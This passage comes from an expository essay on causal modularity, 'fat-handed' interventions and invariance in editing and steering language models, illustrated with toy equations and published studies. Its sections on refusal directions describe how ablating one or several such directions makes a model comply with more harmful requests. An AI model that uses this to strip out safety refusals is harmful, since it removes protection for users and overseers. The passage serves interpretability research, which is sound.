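An edit that changes only one rule can still have large collateral effects. Modularity keeps the other rules the same, but their inputs can change, and this can alter behaviors that a surgical edit has to preserve. The block on the Moon, for example, had less friction even though the friction rule was the same.

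Suppose that a model has an internal variable $v$ for how dangerous a request looks, and that it drives both a refusal score $r$ and a warning score $w$:

$$r = 2v, \qquad w = 3v.$$

A question about cleaning products has $v = 1$, so $r = 2$ and $w = 3$. The developer wants the model to answer the question and keep the warning, which means $r = 0$ and $w = 3$. No edit to $v$, however precise, can do this, because $w$ is always one and a half times $r$.

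The editor could go downstream, to where the two paths have separated. Cutting the connection from $v$ to $r$ gives $r = 0$ and leaves $w$ at 3. This is the equivalent of unbolting the rack, and it is surgical with respect to warnings. Unfortunately, the model now refuses nothing, including a request for help with a bomb, which has $v = 4$. A gentler edit gives refusal a cause of its own by subtracting a constant:

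$$r = 2v - 2.$$

The cleaning question now scores 0, and the bomb request scores 6 instead of 8. The editor has separated refusals from warnings but not from each other, so every other refusal score has also fallen by 2, and the model may answer some requests it used to refuse by a small margin.

Goodman-Wilson's fan also has an equivalent here. The editor can set $v$ to 0, which removes both behaviors, and add 3 to $w$ to restore the warning. The mixed adder needed the same kind of double edit. The repair is right for the cleaning question but wrong for most other requests, because every request now gets the same warning score.

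A downstream edit can change refusals without changing warnings only if the paths that produce them separate somewhere. If the same neurons go on to produce both, the editor has to look later in the network. Each word has its own score at the output, but editing those scores changes words instead of behaviors, so a model that can't write "sorry" when refusing also can't use it to apologize for a mistake.

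Some pairs of behaviors can't be separated at any layer. Ong and colleagues defined minimal answers and initiative in a way that links the two, so they would be linked in any network. Refusals and warnings are linked in one network, but another network might compute them from separate variables.

### Clusters, masks and mental modules

Several other properties also go by the name of modularity, and some of them are much easier to measure. One is clustering. Treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the size of the weight, and then look for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. A common score for this is

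$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{e_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total strength of all links, $e_c$ is the total strength of the links inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the link strengths at each neuron in the cluster. The second term is the value expected by chance, so $Q$ is near zero when the grouping is no better than a random one.

A network can be clustered without being separately editable. Take two clusters with ten links of strength 1 inside each, and one more such link between them. Then $m = 21$, and

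$$Q = 2\left(\tfrac{10}{21} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.45,$$

where the highest possible score for two clusters is 0.5. Now let the first cluster compute $v$ and send it across the single link to the second, where every neuron contributes to both refusals and warnings. Deleting either cluster removes both behaviors, and so does cutting the link. An editor who wants to separate them has to work inside the second cluster, where the clustering gives no help.

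The reverse can happen too. Let $a$ and $b$ be two inputs, each meant to control one output, and leave out the ReLU:

$$h_1 = a + b, \quad h_2 = a - b, \quad y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \quad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2).$$

Every neuron in this network connects to every neuron in the next layer with equally strong links, and no grouping of the neurons has a modularity score above zero. Yet adding 1 to both hidden neurons raises $y_1$ by 1 and leaves $y_2$ unchanged, while adding 1 to $h_1$ and subtracting 1 from $h_2$ raises $y_2$ by 1 and leaves $y_1$ unchanged. Editing along these directions instead of individual neurons therefore separates the two outputs perfectly.

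In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon described a similar but looser property than clustering, which he called near-decomposability: interactions within each part of a system are much stronger than those between parts. His example was a building in which heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly through the walls, so that for a short time one can predict each room's temperature while ignoring the others. Near-decomposability concerns the strength of interactions, but a weak link can still carry something important. For example, the single link between the two clusters carries $v$, which both behaviors depend on.

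The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in another sense, for parts of the mind, such as those that handle vision, that do one kind of job and have little access to what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. As Goodman-Wilson points out, causal modularity applies to individual causal links in any system, and it doesn't require a part to process information or keep it from other parts.

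A more direct method is to look for the weights that a task needs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) criticized earlier work for clustering neurons, because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. The researchers froze a trained network and trained a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. They trained it so that the network would perform well on one of two tasks while keeping few weights. They then inverted the mask, removing the weights it had kept, and tested the network on both tasks to see whether only the first task needed those weights.

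In one experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, with the sums taken modulo 100. It learned addition twice, with mostly separate weights, although the researchers expected it to learn addition once and reuse it. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a plain feedforward network, accuracy after the removal was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second, so the removal was less complete and did some damage to the second pair.

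Csordás and colleagues consider the network's failure to reuse addition a fault because it wastes data and makes generalization harder. But the failure helps an editor, since removing a single adder used for both pairs would have ruined both sums. Reusing parts makes a network more efficient, but it also makes it harder to change one behavior without affecting others.

They also found that weight sharing depended more on where a task's inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. When addition and multiplication used the same input and output neurons, the network shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. A language model's behaviors all take in text and produce text, so if the same tendency holds in large models, behaviors should be most separate in the middle layers, though these networks were tiny by comparison.

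*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later, similar experiment on six large language models, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to it and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Ablating the neurons for a language task cut accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. These models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. When the researchers ablated neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed sentences.

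This is good evidence that language can be separated from reasoning in these models, at least on average. Language neurons were also the most selective of the four kinds. But if the goal is to remove a single language skill, the 20.4% is a collateral effect. The ablation therefore looks surgical only if the list of protected behaviors leaves out other language tasks.

### Degrees of modularity

Results like this are easier to describe if modularity comes in degrees and is relative to a class of changes, as Woodward (2013) says in *Mechanistic Explanation*. The rule for one part may survive some changes elsewhere but not others, or it may change only slightly. His extreme example of low modularity is a hypothetical gene network in which knocking out one gene reorganizes the whole network, adding and removing links unrelated to that gene. A trained neural network with frozen weights can't rewire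 itself like that, although its later layers may compensate for a missing part.

Woodward also treats modularity as a property of descriptions. A description of the brain in terms of "emotion" and "cognitive judgement" may be far from modular, while one in terms of neurons is more modular. Similarly, a language model is fully modular when described activation by activation, but may hardly be modular when described by behaviors such as refusing and warning. Both descriptions are correct, but people who ask for an edit have the behavioral one in mind.

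Descriptions between these two extremes can be coarser or finer. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into groups and labels each group by the texts that activate it most. With ten groups, one covers algorithmic programming, which splits into several when there are twenty, including one for analyzing and debugging code. A group for linguistics or translation often sits where the others meet, which the researchers take as a sign that many domains use it. If they are right, that group is a shared cause, and dividing the neurons around it more finely will not make it safe to edit.

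The choice of variables can also hide a connection between mechanisms. Goodman-Wilson draws the toaster once with the lever and once without it. In the second drawing, nothing connects the rack to the heating coil, so it looks as if someone could set either one alone. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know about $v$ and lists refusals and warnings as separate behaviors leaves out the variable that connects them.

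## Fat-handed edits: changing several things at once

A developer who knows every variable in a network can still accidentally change two of them when trying to change one. Philosophers call such an edit fat-handed. The term goes back at least to 2005, when Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* credited it to Kevin Kelly. It comes from chess, where a player with a fat hand reaches for one piece and knocks over its neighbors.

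Scheines calls an intervention on $X$ fat-handed if it directly causes $X$ and also directly causes the outcome $Y$ or another cause of $Y$. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, 2020) defines an intervention as fat-handed if it causes $Y$ along two or more paths. Under both definitions, a fat-handed intervention violates Woodward's condition M2, and whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the outcome. For example, a vector that is meant to make replies formal but also makes them longer is fat-handed with respect to the cost of producing a reply, but possibly not with respect to the reply's language.

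If the extra route from the intervention to $Y$ goes through a third variable that the researcher has measured, the researcher can control for it by comparing cases in which that variable has the same value. But if the intervention acts on $Y$ directly, Scheines considers the problem fatal to causal inference.

Steering has a direct route of this sort, because the added vector stays in the residual stream until the end. If the vector overlaps with the direction for the word "sorry", the model will write "sorry" more often even if no attention head or neuron responds to the vector. A researcher can remove this direct effect in a network by subtracting the vector again just before the last step, then see how much of the change in behavior remains.

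In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy studied chemicals that act on proteins in human immune cells, where nobody knows exactly which proteins each chemical targets. They added each chemical to the causal graph as an extra node and had an algorithm learn its targets and the rest of the graph from the data. This worked in simulations with five variables, but it left more uncertainty than when the targets were known and the amount of data was the same. People who edit neural networks can skip this step for neurons, because a computer can record every activation before and after the edit.

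### Changes that come through the target

Many unwanted changes occur even when an edit alters only its target, because the target itself has several effects. In the model whose danger variable drives both refusals and warnings, editing that variable alone still changes both.

A fat-handed edit needs to be more precise. If the damage comes through the target itself, more precision won't help, and the editor has to intervene further downstream or pick another target. To tell these problems apart, researchers can apply the edit and then restore the target variable to its old value while leaving the edit's other changes in place. Any effects that remain did not come through the target.

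Cartwright's paper on modularity has an equation for this. Someone turns a knob that moves the target $x_1$ by $b_1$ and moves other variables $x_2, \dots, x_m$ by $b_2, \dots, b_m$. A unit of each $x_j$ changes the outcome by $c_j$. As Cartwright shows, the change in the outcome per unit of change in $x_1$ is then

$$c_1 + A, \qquad A = \frac{b_2c_2 + \dots + b_mc_m}{b_1}.$$

The experimenter wants $c_1$, and $A$ is whatever arrives by other routes.

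Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a formal tone adds to a reply's score for expertise, and steers the model with a formality vector. Each unit of the vector raises formality by $b_1 = 1$, and each unit of formality raises the score by $c_1 = 0.5$. The vector also raises hedging by $b_2 = 0.8$, and each unit of hedging changes the score by $c_2 = -0.25$. Hedging therefore adds $A = -0.2$ to the measured effect, which comes to 0.3, or 60% of the true 0.5. If hedging lowered the score more, say with $c_2 = -0.7$, the measured effect would be $-0.06$, and the researcher would conclude that a formal tone makes replies seem slightly less expert.

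Cartwright uses the equation to argue that a good experiment doesn't require an intervention that affects the outcome by only one route. The experimenter needs to know the value of $A$ in any case, and zero is just one possible value. In drug trials, for example, doctors give the control group a pill without the drug so that the effect of patients' raised hopes cancels out, instead of looking for a way to give the drug without raising hopes. The equivalent for the formality vector is a second run in which someone raises hedging by 0.8 and leaves formality unchanged. The score changes by 0.3 in the first run and $-0.2$ in the second, and the difference of 0.5 is the effect the researcher wanted to measure. A random vector of the same length would be an easier control, but it would only account for the general disturbance caused by changing activations.

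The subtraction is exact only if the effects are additive, and in a network with thresholds they may not be. It also corrects only the measurement, so a user of the steered model still has to read all that hedging.

### Setting total cholesterol

An edit can also go wrong because one name covers several things. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is made up of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL promotes heart disease, HDL protects against it, and total cholesterol is medium if one of the two is high and the other low. Using invented numbers, they put the probability of heart disease at 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and at 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could prevent or cause a great deal of heart disease, depending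 on which of the two is high.

A randomized trial would not reveal the problem. Its result would depend on which drug the doctors happened to use, and they could not tell from that result that another drug could have produced the opposite one.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, distinguishes this from the case of an extra route, where $X$ still has a definite effect on $Y$ that an experimenter may be able to recover with a correction like Cartwright's. Total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease to recover, however carefully anyone intervenes. Holding HDL fixed doesn't help, because an intervention on the total is then an intervention on LDL. Dong advises replacing the variable with its components unless the ambiguity is small enough to be tolerable.

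A variable can be a good target for changing one outcome but not another. In a second version of the example, medium total cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever component is high, so its effect on heart disease is definite. But the probability of another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still either 0.2 or 0.9.

"Expertise", the quality that Cho and colleagues tried to restore with a vector, may well be like total cholesterol, which combines components with different effects. A reply can seem more expert because it has more technical words, more detail or a more confident tone. Two teams could each raise expertise by ten points and get opposite effects on concision, even if neither accidentally changed anything else.

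### What psychologists are up against

In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue that interventions on thoughts and feelings are typically fat-handed, because experimenters can influence them only indirectly, through instructions, tasks and other stimuli. Nobody can currently make a person feel a loss of control without also affecting motivation, attention or anxiety.

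Their main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a resource that people use up. In a typical experiment, participants resist the temptation to eat cookies and then do worse on a difficult puzzle. (A later replication in many laboratories found hardly any effect.) Resisting the cookies perhaps used up their self-control, but it may also have left them annoyed or less motivated, and either could make them do worse on the puzzle. Psychologists can't easily check which of these states changed, because they measure them through self-reports and behavior. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, adds that such interventions are probably soft as well as fat-handed, and that no conceptual tools exist for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both.

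People who prompt a language model are in much the same position as these psychologists. They can tell it to be concise, but they can't control what else that instruction changes. Researchers who edit a model are better off, since they can set activations directly and compare runs on the same input.

Researchers still have to say what the edit changed, and a record of several thousand numbers per token doesn't come with labels. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, describes a related problem in psychology. Some patients who report "impaired concentration" mean that their mind goes blank, others that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, and others that they drift off topic. Eronen argues that these are different states with different causal relationships, so a questionnaire that treats them as one variable isn't measuring any single thing. Labels such as "helpful"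 and "expert" could also each cover several different states, in which case a researcher couldn't tell even from a complete record of the activations whether an edit had changed "helpfulness".

### Overlapping directions

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the parts of a network that researchers intervene on, including a layer's whole output, single neurons and attention heads, groups of neurons, and directions that don't line up with any neuron. Overwriting a layer's whole output is about as fat-handed as an edit can get, since it replaces everything the layer was carrying. Editing along a direction can be much narrower, but the network's code doesn't specify these directions, so researchers need an extra tool to find them, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

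An edit can be fat-handed because of how a researcher found the direction to edit. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions certain demographic groups. Suppose a model stores these two features on separate axes, each with the value 0 or 1. A researcher estimates the toxicity direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on toxic ones. If 60% of the toxic prompts mention a demographic group and only 20% of the harmless ones do, the result is $(1, 0.4)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Steering along it would also make the model act as if the prompt had mentioned such a group. Using toxic and harmless prompts that mention these groups equally often would fix this.

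Better prompts can't fix superposition, which makes even a perfectly measured direction fat-handed. Let the score for behavior $j$ be $s_j = w_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w_j$ is a direction of length 1 that later layers use to read out the behavior. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the score by

$$\alpha\,(w_j \cdot v).$$

The edit leaves behavior $j$ alone only if $v$ is perpendicular to $w_j$.

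In two dimensions, let the target have $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and let a second behavior have $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The obvious edit is to add $2w_1$, which raises the target's score by 2. It also raises the other score by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. To avoid this, the editor can take $w_1$ and remove the part that lies along $w_2$:

$$v = w_1 - 0.6\,w_2 = (0.64, -0.48).$$

Now $w_2 \cdot v = 0.384 - 0.384 = 0$, so the second behavior doesn't change. But $w_1 \cdot v = 0.64$, so each unit of $\alpha$ has only 64% as much effect on the target. To get the full 2 points, the editor needs $\alpha = 3.125$, which moves the activations a distance of 2.5 instead of 2. The extra distance is modest here, but it rises steeply with the overlap. With an overlap of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the activations would have to move about seven times as far as with the plain edit.

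Now suppose we add a third behavior with $w_3 = (0, 1)$. To leave it unchanged, the edit's second coordinate must be zero. To leave the second behavior unchanged as well, the first coordinate must also be zero, so no nonzero edit leaves both unchanged.

In general, an added vector can move the target without changing any protected behavior if and only if $w_1$ is not a weighted sum of the protected directions. In the example it is such a sum, since $w_1 = (w_2 - 0.8\,w_3)/0.6$. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the directions of the other features usually span the whole space. Every possible $w_1$ is then a weighted sum of them, and no added vector can move the target while protecting all the other features.

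An edit doesn't have to protect them exactly, though, because the definition of a surgical edit includes a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. An edit that raises its target by 2 would shift a typical other feature by 0.03, and even the most affected of 100,000 features by only about 0.14. Many neurons ignore inputs below some threshold, so shifts of this size may well disappear in the next layer. But the combined size of all 100,000 shifts (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about five times the change in the target, so a behavior that draws on thousands of features could move noticeably if the shifts happened to line up. Features in a trained network also aren't random directions, and where two behaviors have much in common, their directions may overlap by far more than 1/64.

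### Perpendicular at one layer

An edit that is exactly perpendicular to a protected direction at one layer can still affect the protected feature at later layers. The rescaling steps in a transformer are enough to cause this. For example, an activation of $(3, 4)$, with one feature on each axis, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ when rescaled to length 1. If a researcher ablates the first feature, the activation becomes $(0, 4)$, which rescales to $(0, 1)$. The second feature has gone from 0.8 to 1, although the ablation didn't change it directly. Later neurons that take both features as inputs can mix them further.

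The edit changed only the first feature directly, and the second changed as a downstream effect, so strictly speaking the edit was not fat-handed. That distinction matters to a researcher working out what causes what, but it doesn't help a developer who promised not to change the second behavior.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues took a known direction that controls whether a model refuses and trained a second, perpendicular direction that also controls refusal. They ablated one direction while the model read 128 harmful instructions, and measured how closely the last token's activations lined up with the other direction at each layer (their cosine similarity). In the later layers, ablating either direction weakened the other.

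They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda),$$

and the same holds with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exchanged. Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when someone ablates $\mu$ throughout. The condition can't be met by geometry at a single layer, so the researchers trained for it, with a penalty on any change in the two cosines.

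In Gemma 2 2B, they found another direction that controlled refusal, and it and the original direction hardly affected each other. By repeating the search, they found several more, each nearly independent of all the earlier ones, although the later ones controlled refusal less. Ablating more of them together made the model comply with more harmful requests, as one would expect if they belong to separate mechanisms.

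If so, "make the model refuse less" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to medium". An editor can do it through any of several mechanisms, which may have different side effects.

Representational independence also guarantees less than its name suggests. Wollschläger and colleagues trained for it at the last token of harmful instructions, and each test covers one pair of directions, so passing doesn't show that an edit leaves warnings or grammar intact. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an ablation that doubled every activation would also pass.

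### Scoring isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes the target answer and leaves others alone. Each edit is a patch that tries to copy one attribute between entities, such as the continent from a model's representation of Tokyo into its representation of Paris. The cause score is the share of cases in which the target answer changes as intended, so that the model now places Paris in Asia. The isolate score is the share in which the other answers stay the same, so that the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The overall score is the average of the two, so a patch that does nothing gets 50%.

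On Llama 2 7B, the best method in the original comparison was a version of distributed alignment search that trained the rotation for both scores at once. *MIB*, a larger benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), later included RAVEL among its tasks. Distributed alignment search again did best, while the directions found by sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons, even though people train autoencoders to separate features.

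RAVEL's isolate score can't distinguish a fat-handed edit from a precise one with downstream effects. Suppose a model works out a city's continent from its country, and a patch directly changes only Paris's country, to Japan. The model will then place Paris in Asia, and RAVEL would count the new continent as a failure of isolation. Whether it is a failure depends on what the editor wanted. Someone correcting a mistake about the country would want the continent to change too.

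The cause score has a blind spot of its own, because a patch can produce the right answer by the wrong route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described patches that work by activating a pathway that normally lies dormant. Here is a small network in which this happens. The input $x$ is either 1 or $-1$, and

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

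The output always equals $x$ and gets its value from $h_3$. It does not depend on $h_1$. A change in $h_2$ would change the output a lot, but $h_2$ is zero on every input.

Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ from a run on $x = -1$. This component is determined by the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is 0.5 in the first run and $-0.5$ in the second. The patch therefore lowers both neurons by 1, changing the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times (-1) + 1 = -1$, just as if the patch had changed how the network represents $x$. But $h_3$, the neuron that carries $x$ to the output in every ordinary run, is still 1. The output changed because the two runs differ in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and the patch turned part of that difference into a change in $h_2$, which does affect the output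 but is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models, both when the models recalled facts and when they had to name the recipient of a gift. They called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

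Wu and colleagues have a point about the definition, because a real feature can lie partly along directions that the output ignores. But $h_2$ shows that the three-neuron patch is misleading. Anyone who recorded that neuron on ordinary inputs would see that it never changes, so it can't be how the network normally represents $x$.

Someone who only wants to flip the output might not care. But if other parts of the network also read $h_2$, they now receive a value they never received in training, and the edit may have side effects that no one would predict from studying $h_3$.

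### Features are made of neurons

According to one philosophical argument, every edit to a feature is fat-handed. Neurons make up features, so changing a feature always means changing neurons. In the mixed adder, for example, setting $S$, the sum of the first two numbers, meant changing both neurons. But the neurons also cause the output. Under a strict reading of condition M4, the editor must hold every other cause of the output fixed, so no edit to $S$ is allowed.

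Philosophers of biology met this problem in Carl Craver's account of mechanisms. He held that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a whole's behavior if an ideal intervention on the part changes the whole, and an ideal intervention on the whole changes the part. In *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), Romero pointed out that this clashes with Woodward's theory, under which such interventions would show that parts and wholes cause each other, an idea many philosophers consider incoherent. Romero proposed that the interventions are instead fat-handed, meaning that they change the part and the whole together.

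Baumgartner and colleagues argue that any intervention on a whole is fat-handed. Whenever a whole changes, at least one of its parts changes at the same moment, and simultaneous changes can't be cause and effect. An intervention that changes the whole must therefore affect the whole and the part by separate routes, which makes it fat-handed.

The argument assumes that the whole is something in addition to its parts. That may be true of a brain, but it is hard to believe of $S$, which is just a name for $(2h_1 - h_2)/3$. If a feature is only a pattern in the neurons, then the edit makes one change that can be described in two ways, and there is no second route by which it affects behavior.

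Woodward responded to the problem by adding an exemption in 2015. An intervention on a large-scale variable now also counts as an intervention on the parts that fix its value, so changing those parts doesn't disqualify the intervention. Baumgartner and colleagues object that this is circular for anyone still trying to find out which parts those are. Their example is an electronic amplifier with a heat sink that has come loose. A hammer blow that smashes both the heat sink and a transistor will stop the amplification, but this doesn't make the heat sink part of how the amplifier works.

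Baumgartner and colleagues propose allowing only "horizontally surgical" interventions. Such an intervention may change the whole and a part at the same time, but it may directly change at most one thing at each lower level. The hammer fails this test because it hits two components. Given their assumptions about parts and wholes, they prove that any part that passes the test helps make up the whole.

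Overwriting a single neuron is horizontally surgical. Changing $h_1$ in the mixed adder changes $S$, which confirms that $h_1$ is part of what makes up $S$. But as an edit to $S$, it is still fat-handed in the ordinary sense, because it also changes $x_3$. An editor needs nearly the opposite of horizontal surgicality and must be allowed to change many neurons at once, as long as the other features keep their values. Woodward's exemption allows this, and the circularity is harmless once someone has worked out the map from neurons to features.

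Superposition brings the difficulty back in another form, because the features themselves are no longer separate variables. In the two-dimensional example with three behaviors, $w_2 = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_3$, and so for every possible activation

$$s_2 = 0.6\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_3.$$

The second score is a combination of the other two, much as total cholesterol is a combination of LDL and HDL. Nobody can raise $s_1$ while holding both other scores fixed, just as nobody can raise a patient's LDL while holding HDL and the total fixed. Adding $2w_1$ raises $s_1$ by 2 and $s_2$ by 1.2, and leaves $s_3$ unchanged. With the exemption, this is a good intervention on $s_1$, and a researcher can use it to find out what $s_1$ does. But it is not a surgical edit if $s_2$ is the score for a behavior that users rely on.

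## Invariance: whether an edit's effect holds elsewhere

An edit can leave every other behavior alone and still be of little use, because it may work only on the prompts that someone tried. What it lacks in that case is invariance. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, calls a causal relation invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on the cause. His example is an equation for the height $Y$ of a plant:

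$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where $X_1$ is the amount of fertilizer, $X_2$ the amount of water, and $U$ everything else. The equation may give the right answer when a gardener adds a little more fertilizer. It will fail if the gardener adds a truckload, or if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. The truckload is outside the range of interventions over which the relation holds, and the heat is outside its range of background conditions. Gardeners can still use the equation if they stay inside both ranges.

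A pattern can hold under many background conditions and still fail under intervention. If all the coins in Woodward's pocket are dimes, that stays true whatever the weather, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. Similarly, even if a neuron is active whenever a model replies in French, activating it may not make the model reply in French.

Invariance is different from modularity. Suppose a model's refusal score is $r = h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ is active only on harmful English prompts and $h_2$ only on harmful French ones. If nothing else depends on $h_1$, ablating it stops refusals in English without side effects, but the model still refuses in French. Subtracting a vector might instead stop refusals in every language but also remove warnings, apologies and most of the model's politeness. That edit has a wide range of invariance but isn't surgical. The two properties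 are still related. Woodward describes modularity as an invariance of the coefficients, so changing $a_1$, the effect of fertilizer on height, should leave $a_2$ unchanged.

Woodward has also described three related properties of causal relations, called stability, specificity and proportionality. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested features in the language model Llama 3.1 that include examples of all three.

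A relation is stable to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. When researchers amplified a feature labeled as regret, mourning and sadness, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story, even though the prompt invites a happy one. It also gave a sentence about summer a sad ending.

A relation is specific if the cause has one effect instead of many, or if different settings of the cause give different effects, as with a radio dial but not a light switch. When asked for an example of a bird, the model normally output "hummingbird." With a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" turned up to 2, 5 or 10, it output "American robin" every time. The feature's strength worked more like a switch than a dial, and turning it up didn't make the model name a pigeon.

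A description of a cause is proportional if it has the right amount of detail for the effect. One feature was labeled "references to coffee", but turning it down also made the model replace "coffin" with words like "casket" in a sentence about a funeral, because the feature responds to the letters "coff". Someone relying on the label would not have expected the edit to change that sentence.

### Strength and layer

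Ronge and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's results on feature steering hold on an open model. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a published set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had labeled each feature based on texts that activate it. The researchers turned features up or down and read what Llama wrote next.

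The basic result held. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with a coffee feature in layer 18 applied at strength 2, the continuation was coffee. At strength −2, the model did not produce the word even when a prompt about Swedish breakfasts and Brazilian harvests strongly suggested it.

The effects at other strengths were less predictable. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and changed it to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, with coffee mentioned later. At 8 the grammar also began to break down. The researchers show only one continuation for each setting, and the model picks its words partly at random, so the soccer answer may be partly due to chance.

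The breakdown at high strength is easier to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates a narrow range of invariance with a spring, whose force rises in proportion to the stretch until the spring breaks. In a transformer, the blocks read a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so a large enough addition shrinks everything else in that copy to almost nothing. The earlier activation $(3, 4)$ rescales to $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an editor adds 10 along the first axis, it becomes $(13, 4)$, which rescales to about $(0.96, 0.29)$. If the editor adds 100 instead, the second number shrinks to about 0.04, and whatever it represented, such as the grammar of the sentence so far, is almost gone.

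Anthropic's study of steering against bias reported a safe range of steering strengths, from −5 to 5, that did little harm to the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that this test can't show whether the steering worked, because a feature that does nothing at strength 5 would leave the score unchanged. Some of the features they tried had no visible effect below strength 10.

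Steering also worked best in the middle layers of the network. In early layers it tended to produce chaos, and in late layers it had little influence. This is an impression from many examples, since the researchers did not have the resources to measure it.

### Prompts and labels

People choose which feature to edit by its label, but the label is often a poor prediction of where the edit will work. A feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography, and turning it down made the model avoid the word "exposure" when writing about cameras. Another feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

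Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. To test whether the features differed as their labels suggested, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms for each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured how strongly every feature responded to every list. If the labels were informative, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list, but only two of the five did. On the list for wine and coffee, the matching feature scored 0.48, while the one for "coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38.

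Features with the same label also behaved differently in different layers. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the label "references to coffee", but they responded to different words in the same text and changed the model's output in different ways. Each autoencoder learns from only one layer, so features from different layers need not match.

These are selected examples from one model, so they can't show how common such failures are. The researchers argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough to worry about a method meant for safety. They suggest treating features more like drugs, which doctors may use without fully understanding how they work, as long as trials have established their effects on patients.

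### From one model to another

A steering vector doesn't transfer directly from one model to another, because the two models' axes are unrelated. The method for making the vector might transfer, though. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a handful of models.

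Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model given "hot, cold; tall, short; big" will usually continue with "small". To make a function vector, a researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts like this and sums the averages. Adding the result to the residual stream at one layer should make the model give opposites without examples. To use a task vector, which is simpler, the researcher copies the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them.

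Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
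| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
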